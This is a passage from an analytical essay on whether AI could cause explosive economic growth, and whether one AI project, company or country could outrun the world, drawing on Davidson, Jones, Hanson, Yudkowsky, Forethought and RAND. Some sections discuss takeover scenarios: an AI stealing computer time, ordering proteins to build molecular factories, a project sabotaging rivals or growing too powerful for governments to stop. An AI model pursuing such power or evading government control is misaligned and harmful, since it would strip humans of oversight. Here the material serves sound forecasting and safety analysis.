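Davidson and colleagues set β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy. With those values, doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, makes chips 32 times as good and raises general technology by 25%.

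| Where machines do a fraction f of the work | Left side of the condition | f at which it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | f × (1 + 5 + 1 + 0.48) | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | f × (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Hardware research only | f × 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | f × 1 | 100% |

The first three of these thresholds match the ones in the paper. All of them are very low, mainly because of the 5 in the hardware term. If β for hardware were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the first three would be 20%, 29% and 40%. Chip research has been extraordinarily productive for half a century, but improvements may get harder to find as components approach the size of atoms.

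Crossing a threshold also doesn't make growth sudden. Suppose chips currently double in quality every two years and AI helps only with hardware research. If AI did 22% of that research, just above the threshold, each doubling would take 1.4% less time than the one before, and chip quality would reach infinity in about 145 years. If AI did all of it, each doubling would take 43% less time, and quality would reach infinity in less than five years.

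The simplified condition leaves out weak links. It assumes that 1% more machine labour always raises research effort by f%, however abundant machines become, which is true only if σ is 1. If σ is lower, f has to be the machines' share of research spending, which shrinks as machine labour grows. Suppose machines account for 20% of spending on hardware research and σ is one half. If machine labour rose tenfold and nobody automated another task, the share would fall to 2.4%, far below the threshold.

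Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as machines take over new tasks fast enough. Growth also depended on the pace of automation in the 2017 model. The two sides disagree more about how fast automation will be than about the theory.

### Why automating software research alone is a borderline case

If AI did all software research and nothing else, the sum in the condition would be exactly 1, the borderline between progress that accelerates and progress that fades. A small contribution from outside software research could therefore decide whether progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, with the pace of AI progress taken from recent trends. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified condition, automating 5% of everything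 else raises the sum from 1 to 1.32, and hardware research accounts for 0.25 of that increase. If β for software were 1.2, the sum would still be above 1, at 1.16.

The six years begin once software research is fully automated, and the simulation doesn't predict when that would happen. Output can't actually become infinite, for the reasons given earlier, and the time needed to build chip factories could slow growth well before it reached any final limit. The simulation is better evidence for a very large acceleration within a few years of full automation than for any particular level of output.

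In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI research can't be fully automated while humans still do 95% of other work. The model assumes that researchers use the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so a single process automates the production of both goods and ideas. But AI research could well be a special case, because its tasks mostly happen on computers and its results are quick to test. If so, the model may leave out the most likely route to a sudden acceleration.

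Given the borderline result, a lone laboratory would probably need gains from outside software. Other companies do most chip research, and the laboratory's AI can speed up that research only if those companies use the AI or the laboratory designs chips itself. A laboratory that kept its AI secret and worked only on software would be relying on β being below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic feedback loop can also run through a single company. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys computers and data to improve the AI further. Suppose a 1% improvement brings in 1% more revenue, and spending that revenue improves the AI by a further 0.3%. That adds 0.3 to the laboratory's loop, about as much as automating 5% of the rest of the economy adds in the simplified condition. This could happen with almost no change in national output. The loop would weaken once the company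 bought so many chips that its orders drove up their price.

### What a much smarter mind adds

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that people should discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a smarter mind would achieve at a given task, and how soon. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this into a calculation. (Both he and Charles Jones worked on the 2017 paper with Aghion.)

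He divides research into tasks that machines do and tasks that people do. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. About one-third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If σ is one half and machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by a factor of

[1 − (1/3) × (1 − 1/√λ)]^(−2).

If λ is infinite, the result is 1.5², or 2.25. The exponent is higher than in the formula for the whole economy because the laboratory can move its budget to the tasks that are still slow.

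The next table extends the calculation to machines that also take over human research tasks. It assumes that machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

| Machines' productivity at each task | No further human tasks automated | Half of human tasks automated | 90% of human tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 times higher | 1.7 | 4.1 | 14 |
| 100 times higher | 2.0 | 6.8 | 59 |
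| Infinite | 2.25 | 9 | 225 |

If machines take over no new tasks, making them ten times as productive speeds up research by about 70%, and another tenfold gain adds little. The limit of 2.25 times the current speed is too high for AI alone, because greater intelligence doesn't make a centrifuge spin faster. If AI does only half of the tasks that now use equipment and materials, the limit falls to 1.44 times the current speed.

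Much larger gains come from giving AI more kinds of work. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over more than half of people's research tasks, however clever it was. Amodei has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In this model, they would speed up research less than tenfold in any field where more than half of the human work had to be done away from a computer.

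The speedup would therefore differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, and a superintelligent AI could speed it up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made one important step in drug research far faster, but Benjamin Jones thinks that on its own it has not sped up the search for drugs very much.

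His value for σ comes partly from a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median σ of about one half. But that study compared teams of different people, not research done with better or worse machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

The model also assumes a fixed number of experiments, but a smarter researcher might need fewer. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, and one candidate in ten succeeds. Instant design would cut the ten years to eight, a gain of 25%. If better design also raised the success rate to five in ten, the same time and money spent on trials would yield five times as many drugs, and the total gain would be more than sixfold. But the first of these drugs would still be eight years away, because the trials would take just as long. A superintelligent AI might therefore greatly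 increase progress without making it sudden.

### From faster research to a faster economy

Bottlenecks appear again when discoveries reach the wider economy. Suppose productivity starts to rise 10% a year in half of the economy and stays at 1% in the other half. Overall growth is 5.5% a year at first. If σ is one half, people spend a shrinking share of their income on the fast half's products as those products get cheaper. Overall growth falls to 3.6% after 20 years and 1.9% after 50, even though productivity in the fast half still rises 10% a year.

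Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". AI would have to overcome the slowest tasks within a field of research, and do so in most fields. He also points out that much smaller accelerations would matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

His argument is stronger against a lasting tenfold acceleration than against a brief one. In the example, the first year's growth is already several times the old rate, and the decline takes decades. For growth to rise suddenly, AI would have to speed up many large industries at once, though not every industry.

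### Capabilities that improve AI and capabilities that raise output

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow capabilities. Much of this discussion treats AI capability as a single quantity, which implies that an AI good at improving AI would also be good at running a factory or designing a drug.

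AI research could therefore accelerate while the economy does not. AI learns most easily when a computer can immediately check the result, such as whether code runs faster or a proof is correct. Negotiating a contract or repairing a boiler gives slower and less certain feedback, and the data for learning these jobs may be scarce. Making the software a thousand times as efficient might produce an AI that is brilliant at AI research but only a little better at these jobs.

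Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate includes how much of each gain in software efficiency carries over to those capabilities. Suppose every 1% gain in efficiency makes the next gains arrive 1.2% faster in absolute terms. Because 1.2 is above 1, the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising. But if each 1% gain also shrinks the carry-over by 0.3%, the combined figure is 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth rate of broad capabilities keeps falling even as AI research speeds up.

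Cunningham and colleagues admit that the sharp division is a simplification. An AI that was superhuman at programming and mathematics would have some effect on the economy, and what it learned might eventually carry over to other work. It could also help design better robots or collect the missing data. The division is most useful for judging timing, because progress on tests of coding and AI research could accelerate dramatically years before economic output did.

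A narrow acceleration could also end quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of its own development than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a laboratory's computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. Total efficiency nearly doubles, but further gains must then come mostly from the other process. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, even perfect code can only double the speed.

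They expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as in testing a new design for the model itself. A laboratory experiencing a spurt of rapid gains might easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

Both sides use models in which full automation leads to hyperbolic growth but slow, partial automation does not. They disagree mainly about the values of a few parameters, which better data could determine.

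One is σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3, while the simplified version of the Davidson condition implies a value of 1. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour across the economy. That is closer to their value, but it comes from a period when machines took over tasks gradually. To estimate σ for research, Benjamin Jones suggests using AI tests in which experimenters divide a project into tasks, vary how well each one is done, and measure how much the finished result changes. Most AI tests instead report the average share of correct answers, which implicitly treats success on one task as making up for failure on another.

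Another open question is how much hardware research AI does and how strongly returns to that research diminish. The value of β for hardware affects the Davidson thresholds more than any other number, but the figures AI companies publish about automation mostly concern their own software. Chip designers could report what share of their research spending goes to AI.

That spending share may be the most useful figure to follow, because it reflects both σ and the pace of automation. When σ is below 1, machines' share of spending falls as they get cheaper, unless they take over new tasks quickly enough to raise it. If the share in chip research kept rising towards 20% while AI labour got much cheaper, that would be good evidence for the Davidson result, even in a world with weak links.

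The same comparison for the whole economy is mixed so far. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 72% in 2000, but capital's share of income fell from 35% to 33%, as it would if weak links were holding back the gains from automation. By 2023, machines did 81% of tasks and capital's share had risen to 42%. That rise would fit with automation having begun to outweigh the weak links, but capital income also includes rents and monopoly profits, which can rise without new machines.

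## Whether one AI project could outrun the rest of the world

A project that starts very small could raise the world's economic growth rate within a few years if its output grew fast enough. Suppose an AI project produces 0.05% of world output and multiplies its output by ten every year, while everyone else's output grows 3% a year.

| Year | World growth during the year | Project's share of world output at the end |
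|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 43% | 31% |
| 4 | 285% | 82% |

World growth in each year is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by each side's share of world output at the start of the year. The project starts the third year with 4.5% of world output and grows 900%, which adds about 40 percentage points to world growth.

The starting size matters much less than the growth rate. A project a tenth as big would follow almost the same path one year later. But if the original project only doubled its output each year, world growth would take about ten years to pass 30%, and by then the project would produce 28% of world output.

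So one actor could in principle cause a sudden rise in growth, but it would be hard to keep growing tenfold a year while buying chips, power and labour from everyone else. Suppose the project has revenue of $125 billion a year and spends $75 billion of it on other firms' products. Its own contribution to output, which economists call value added, is the remaining $50 billion, or 0.05% of a $100 trillion world economy. Comparing an AI company's revenue with world output therefore overstates the company's size. If the project's purchases grow at the same rate as its revenue, they reach $750 billion after one year, $7.5 trillion after two and $75 trillion after three, which is more than two-thirds of everything the rest of the world would produce.

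The table also assumes that all of the project's output adds to world output. If a third of the project's gain in the third year came from workers and materials that other firms would have used just as productively, world growth that year would be 30% instead of 43%.

### What Yudkowsky's case assumes

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued, in late 2008, about whether one AI project could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that improve other tools. UberTool keeps its best inventions to itself and uses them to invent better ones, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could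 do this with ordinary computer tools, but he thought an AI could. His case assumes that gains in intelligence quickly lead to further gains, that the project's discoveries stay inside it, and that it needs little from anyone else.

Yudkowsky argues that the speed of self-improvement depends on delays in the feedback as well as its strength, which the earlier section on self-improvement covered. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a few neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied at the same rate on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, would similarly avoid the delay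 of waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders, which also makes catch-up growth possible. The ancestors of humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to the chimpanzees. He expected AI projects to be more like species than countries. He thought their designs would differ too much for one project to use another's improvements, and that the leaders wouldn't publish their research anyway.

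The assumption about trade concerns how much of its own supply chain a project can improve. Someone who writes better software still buys chips from one company and electricity from another, and can't make either cheaper. In the debate, Yudkowsky contrasts this with a molecular factory, built with nanotechnology, that could make solar cells for its own energy and find its raw materials nearby. Its owner could reinvest every gain without relying on the outside economy. Yudkowsky calls such a technology "self-swallowing" because it contains its own supply chain.

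In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, such factories already exist and one team gets working software copies of human researchers a day before its rivals. If the copies think 10,000 times as fast as people, they can do about 27 years of work in that day. He didn't expect this to happen, and he noted that the advantage would disappear if the first copies ran on slow computers at a hundredth of human speed. He meant to show that races become less stable when a laboratory result needs no new factory. Today, by contrast, a battery that works 50% better in the laboratory may never reach the market.

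In 2013, Yudkowsky sketched how an AI that starts as software might come to build factories. It would learn to predict protein structures, email designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, and use those proteins to build molecular machines. AlphaFold has since made the first step much easier, but nobody has built a molecular factory. Most of the difficulty evidently lies in the remaining steps, although a far more capable AI might manage them.

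### Hanson's replies, and the answers to them

Hanson's best real example of UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

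Hanson still holds this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that citations to research papers don't show progress arriving in big lumps in any field. The software gains described earlier fit this too, since they came mostly from many small changes.

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools did too little to help people build better tools, and that they left their users' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. This seems to explain why Engelbart failed, but not why AI should depend on a few great insights. A better answer might be that thousands of small insights don't require thousands of firms. If one laboratory could run several million artificial researchers, it could look for the small improvements itself.

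The two also disagreed about whether an AI's knowledge matters more than its design. Hanson defended Cyc, a project that had people enter common-sense facts into a database. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, believed that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If he was right, a clever new design would bring less of an advantage, and rivals could share the knowledge. Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake, saying the program only shuffled English labels. Language models partly support both views. They learn from text without anyone entering facts by hand, but they need enormous amounts of it, and competing laboratories use similar designs and much of the same text.

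Hanson also listed conditions that help the best competitor pull further ahead. Winning once may make it easier to win again, or quality may depend on a few crucial choices. Other conditions keep competitors closer together, such as information leaks, common standards, and trade, which lets a winner's suppliers share in its gains. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor can turn its output into new resources. The two mostly agreed about which conditions matter but disagreed about how strong each would be for AI.

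Hanson thinks that people who imagine the future underestimate how much modern producers rely on one another. They picture self-sufficient space colonies and factories, although nobody has bothered to build a self-sufficient town under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. A machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside, so countries could approach full self-replication together, without one of them suddenly achieving it. He also thought that designing and debugging products would remain hard even if manufacturing became trivial.

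Hanson argued that the gains from farming and industry were much more widely shared than those from the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all others. He attributes this mainly to information becoming easier to copy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) emphasises instead that industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

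An eightfold rise in share of world output is large for a country, but it would take a company's AI project from 0.05% to only 0.4%. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a reasonable precedent for a large shift of power between nations, but it offers no example of one firm outproducing the world.

Hanson found the timing hardest to believe. He understood Yudkowsky to expect an AI to go from much less intelligent than people to much more intelligent in under a week, too fast for rival teams to catch up or react. Yudkowsky agrees that the size of the returns matters most. In an example he calls too extreme even for him, a trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and molecular factories within five seconds, and no rival happens to find it in the same five seconds. By 2013 he had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view, because open-source chess programs had improved faster once programmers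 shared their methods.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

If a follower takes the same path as the leader L years later, and capability multiplies by G each year, the leader is ahead by a factor of G^L.

| Capability multiplies each year by | Gap after a 1-month lead | Gap after a 3-month lead | Gap after a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
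| 10 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.8-fold | 5.6-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 million | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |

If a follower trails the leader by a fixed delay, steady progress keeps the gap between them the same, however fast that progress is. The gap widens only if progress accelerates or the delay grows.

In at least one prominent case, a competitor matched a leading AI model within months. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement, which included a graph showing how performance rose with thinking time, made such systems much easier to reproduce. A company that sells access to its AI also lets competitors train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot or a chip can take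 it apart to learn how it works.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an online article introducing a report of the same name, says that DeepSeek achieved its result through efficiency and at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. It also warns against concluding too much from this, because two companies with equally good models can have very different economic results. A company with a hundred times as many computers can do far more work with the same model.

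If the laboratory at the top of a ranking of AI models often changes, no laboratory has yet made its lead last, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's premise about secrecy. But the ranking covers only released models, so a laboratory could fall to third place in public while using a better model privately for research.

Leaks might also matter less if the leader improves faster. In an online discussion of the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace. If a rival needs three months to use a stolen design and the leader improves tenfold a year, the design will be 1.8 times worse than the leader's by the time the rival can use it. If the leader improves tenfold a month, it will be a thousand times worse.

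The argument assumes that AI speeds up the leader's research but not the follower's copying. A rival that stole the model would get the AI that does the leader's research, and could put it to work within days if it had the computers. The leader would then need to guard the finished model, a single set of files, more than the thousands of ideas that went into it.

### Whether slightly worse systems come first

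Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up Hanson's side of the debate. He argues that anyone who can build an impressive system could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier, which would already have been valuable. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers his debate with Yudkowsky about this.

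Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" forecast would be far faster than the world economy has grown in modern times. The project in this section's opening example would not fit his rule. If its growth is spread evenly over each year, the first one-year doubling of world output starts after about two years and five months, and output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before that.

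Yudkowsky replied that some inventions either work or don't. The Hiroshima bomb did not follow a series of slightly less destructive atomic bombs, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane was not an enlarged version of one that almost flew. He also pointed to human evolution, saying that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to science and spacecraft.

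Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could improve those abilities enormously. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so if a small change made a product ten times better, somebody would probably have made it already. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it.

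This is a good reason to expect warning signs, but a weaker guide to who will own the technology. One laboratory could build the mediocre, good and excellent versions in turn and keep all three to itself. Continuous progress favours many competitors only if they can buy or easily copy the intermediate versions. The essay reports that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

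### One mind's ability and a society's

People who disagree about a lone superintelligence often mean different things by intelligence. It can mean one mind's ability to reason, learn and remember, or it can mean the ability to achieve goals in general. People achieve most of their goals with tools, institutions and other people, which is why humans can do far more than they could 20,000 years ago even though their brains have changed little. Someone using the broader meaning will think that a superintelligent AI would still depend on instruments, mines, power stations and trained workers, and would advance only as fast as they did.

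Hanson raised a similar doubt in 2008, asking whether a single measure of "smarts" could summarise what very different AI systems can do. The modest effect of faster computers on growth is only weak evidence about AI, because people still had to decide what to calculate. A project with millions of AI workers and its own robots would also have many of the tools and specialised skills that make a society productive. The contrast between one mind and a society would then matter less than how many of those tools and skills the project had acquired.

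Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote influential early work on nanotechnology, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services. One service might design circuits, another might translate, and others might help develop new services. Progress could be very fast without any single system having its own goals and trying to improve itself. This is a reason to doubt that a single AI would cause the growth, but a single firm still could, since it could own most of the services. The firm could also connect them into something that acted like one agent, if customers found that more convenient.

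### Why a country could do it more easily than a company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is big enough for complete world domination. Forethought asks whether a country could gain such a lead just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone.

The argument starts from hyperbolic growth, in which a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose one country produces twice as much as another and therefore grows at 6% a year while the other grows at 3%. If both growth rates rise in proportion to output, after 15 years the bigger economy is 11 times the size of the smaller one. With equal, constant growth rates, it would still be twice as big.

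Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone had the same technology and the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would leave America behind. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to win this way. Forethought thinks the United States could get there, because a gain like Britain's would raise its share to about 70%. (A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, so the calculation probably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

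Under hyperbolic growth, larger economies grow faster, which puts a single company at a disadvantage. A project with 0.05% of world output faces an economy about 2,000 times as big. If both had equally good technology, the rest of the world would grow faster. To outrun it, the project would need much better technology and would have to stay ahead until it was no longer small.

Forethought also considers what would happen if the leader stopped trading. Nobody can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. In one example, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, so the United States keeps its share of world output and can still outgrow the rest. That might be realistic for an economy with farms, mines and factories. A laboratory cut off from its suppliers would lose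 much more than they would, because they could sell to other customers but it would have no other source of chips.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology would spread. Suppose American companies develop superintelligent AI and sell its services abroad. German workers then follow the AI's instructions to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots build more robots there. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new machines would be too. If several AI companies competed for the German business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The US government could ban such sales, but the country would lose income and some American companies would object.

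Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Coordination would be easier for a company, which could refuse to make sales that helped its rivals.

A project might also make a temporary lead permanent by capturing solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have an overwhelming advantage in resources. But this would require a large industrial base, so it would only help a project that was already ahead.

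### What a simulation of two rival blocs adds

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a race between two blocs of countries. The leading bloc has an advantage for three months to two years. After that, the gaps in technology, AI use and computing hardware can each shrink or grow. Better technology makes it easier to use AI widely, wide use teaches the developers how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

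The blocs moved back towards equality in only about 20% of the simulations. In 39% to 62% of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, with the share depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. AI progress reinforced itself in 96% of these extreme cases. In nearly all the others, the leader's higher income paid for hardware that the follower couldn't match.

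These percentages depend heavily on the inputs Sytsma chose. One input is the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself, which he drew uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so most simulations started with the assumption that a technology lead would grow by itself. He presents the results as a range of possibilities, not a forecast.

The upper end of the range also depends on a guess about how much of the leader's progress rivals can copy. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that software accounts for half of AI quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting speed-up after rivals have copied what they can. On these assumptions, the leader's advantage in quality grows by about 65% a year. If the leader kept only a tenth of the speed-up, the advantage would grow by about 23%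 a year. Nobody has measured the fraction the leader keeps, although it may be the most important number in the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

Even the extreme cases were slow by Yudkowsky's standards. Where AI progress reinforced itself, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower. Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's chips and slows its construction of data centres, starting when the leader is five times as rich. A strong version prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Restrictions on hardware have little effect once the leader's advantage comes mainly from AI that improves itself.

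### The race to build physical capital

Forethought considers in an appendix whether one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have nearly all the world's high-quality mental labour, but it would still need factories, robots and power stations.

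The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much for any company to buy. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of machines and uses them to build more. It would have to double its capital almost nine times before it owned more than everyone else.

| Time for the company's capital to double | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years |
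| 1 year | 8.6 years |
| 2 years | 17 years |

Rivals would have to stay behind that whole time. At Forethought's earlier estimate of about a year per doubling, the company would need nearly nine years, and it would be unlikely to keep its monopoly that long. Forethought adds in a later note that a company whose AI had already gone through an intelligence explosion might build much faster. It concludes that one company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

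Outgrowing the world is harder than causing explosive growth, though. If the company's output started at 0.25% of the world total, in line with its capital, and doubled every month, the company would add more than 30% to world output within seven months. It would then produce about a quarter of the total, so explosive growth could begin while the rest of the world still produced far more than the company.

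Present supply chains are much slower than that. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 15 months to 5.5 years for data centres. Worldwide spending on cloud computing was about $410 billion a year in late 2025. The project in the opening example would be spending $750 billion a year on other firms' products after its first year and $7.5 trillion a year after its second. If most of that went on computing, the project would soon need many times more than the whole cloud industry sold in 2025.

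Better software would reduce the need for more computers. If a project made its software five times as efficient each year, it would need only twice as many computers to do ten times as much mental work. That could be enough for one year of explosive growth. On the earlier estimate with σ at one half, making all computer work free would raise world output by half, so a project that achieved this within a year would cause a large, sudden, one-time jump in output. Further growth at that pace would depend on machines and buildings, which better software can't replace.

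### The conditions that have to hold together

A project would be the sole cause of a boom only if nobody else was about to cause the same one. If a rival is three months behind, removing the leader would delay the boom by only three months. The leader's head start therefore has to last at least until the project is big enough to affect the world economy. In the opening example, where the project's output grows tenfold a year, it takes about 2.8 years before world output is 30% higher than it was 12 months earlier. If the project's output grew a thousandfold a year, this would take about 11 months. By comparison, DeepSeek took about four months to follow OpenAI's o1.

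A project could lead by a year or more only if its self-improvement were strong without outside help and its best model stayed secret and secure. It would also have to keep training. If it had a three-month lead and stopped training for two months because its models were behaving dangerously, it would lose two-thirds of that lead unless its rivals stopped too. Yudkowsky expects careful projects to lose time like this constantly, because a project that checks each change before letting its AI modify itself will be slower than one that doesn't, even if the careful project has better researchers or more computers.

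The project also needs suppliers who keep selling to it, or machines that can quickly replace those suppliers. While it still depends on a few chip makers, they can raise their prices and take part of its gains, and a government can stop its growth by stopping deliveries. By the time it no longer depends on them, its factories, mines and power lines will be too large to hide. Governments would then have a strong reason to intervene, since a company with that much industry could also make weapons. The project would have to persuade them not to, or become too powerful for them to stop. (Whether an AI could seize power without this growth is a separate matter.)

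Finally, the world has to be able to use what the project makes. If selling ten times as much halves the price, revenue rises only fivefold, and the project has less to spend on further growth than if the price had held.

These conditions all depend on how fast AI improves, so it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. If an AI improved a thousandfold in a month, leaks would be less useful to rivals, the AI would design around missing parts, and governments would have little time to act, so the conditions would probably all hold. If AI improves only a few times faster than it does now, the leader will probably need its suppliers for years, and its rivals will have time to copy it. The chance that one project could cause the boom alone therefore depends mostly on a very fast intelligence explosion that also quickly speeds up physical production. Estimates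 of the returns to AI research leave such an explosion possible, but there is much less evidence that physical production could speed up at a similar rate.

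## Growth through many adopters, and what has been measured so far

In growth through many adopters, thousands of firms each find uses for the same technology, and output rises as more of them learn to use it well. Electricity and computers raised growth in this way, but both took decades. Growth of this kind doesn't require a single project to guard its discoveries, secure its supplies and build industry at an unprecedented speed, as causing a boom alone would.

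### From a new capability to higher output

For example, an AI model might become able to read a storm damage claim sent to an insurer, compare it with the policy and estimate the cost of repairs. At first nothing changes at the insurer, because a software firm has to turn the model into a product by connecting it to claims databases, testing it on old cases and finding out where it fails. The insurer then gives the product to a few staff, who use it to write summaries.

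Suppose an insurance claim takes two hours to read and then waits six days for a senior assessor's approval. A tool that reads the claim in a minute leaves the customer waiting almost as long as before. The insurer gains far more if it changes who approves what, so that small claims are approved the same day and assessors see only the large or unusual ones. This change requires new rules about responsibility, new training and often new computer systems. Productivity may fall for a while, because staff have to retrain and run the old process alongside the new one.

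Once the new process works, the insurer can cut its premiums, and competitors lose customers until they copy the process. Customers spend what they save on other things, and the claims staff who are no longer needed find other work. National output rises by whatever those staff produce in their new jobs.

Each of these steps takes time, and different firms take them at different times, which smooths growth across the economy. Suppose all firms are the same size and AI doubles a firm's output in the year it reorganises. If one firm in 20 reorganises each year, total output rises by 5% in the first year and 2.6% in the twentieth. National growth stays far below 30%, even though each firm's output doubles within a year. If all the firms reorganised within two years, half in each year, total output would rise by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second. Adoption by many firms can therefore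 cause a sudden rise in growth only if many of them reorganise at about the same time.

### Electric motors in old factories

Edison's first central power stations opened in 1881. Around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and David (1990) estimates that their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

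The effect on productivity came late but suddenly. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Old factory buildings explain much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners at first replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts, as Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could make changes without stopping the others. But this usually required a new building, and it didn't pay to abandon an old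 one that still worked.

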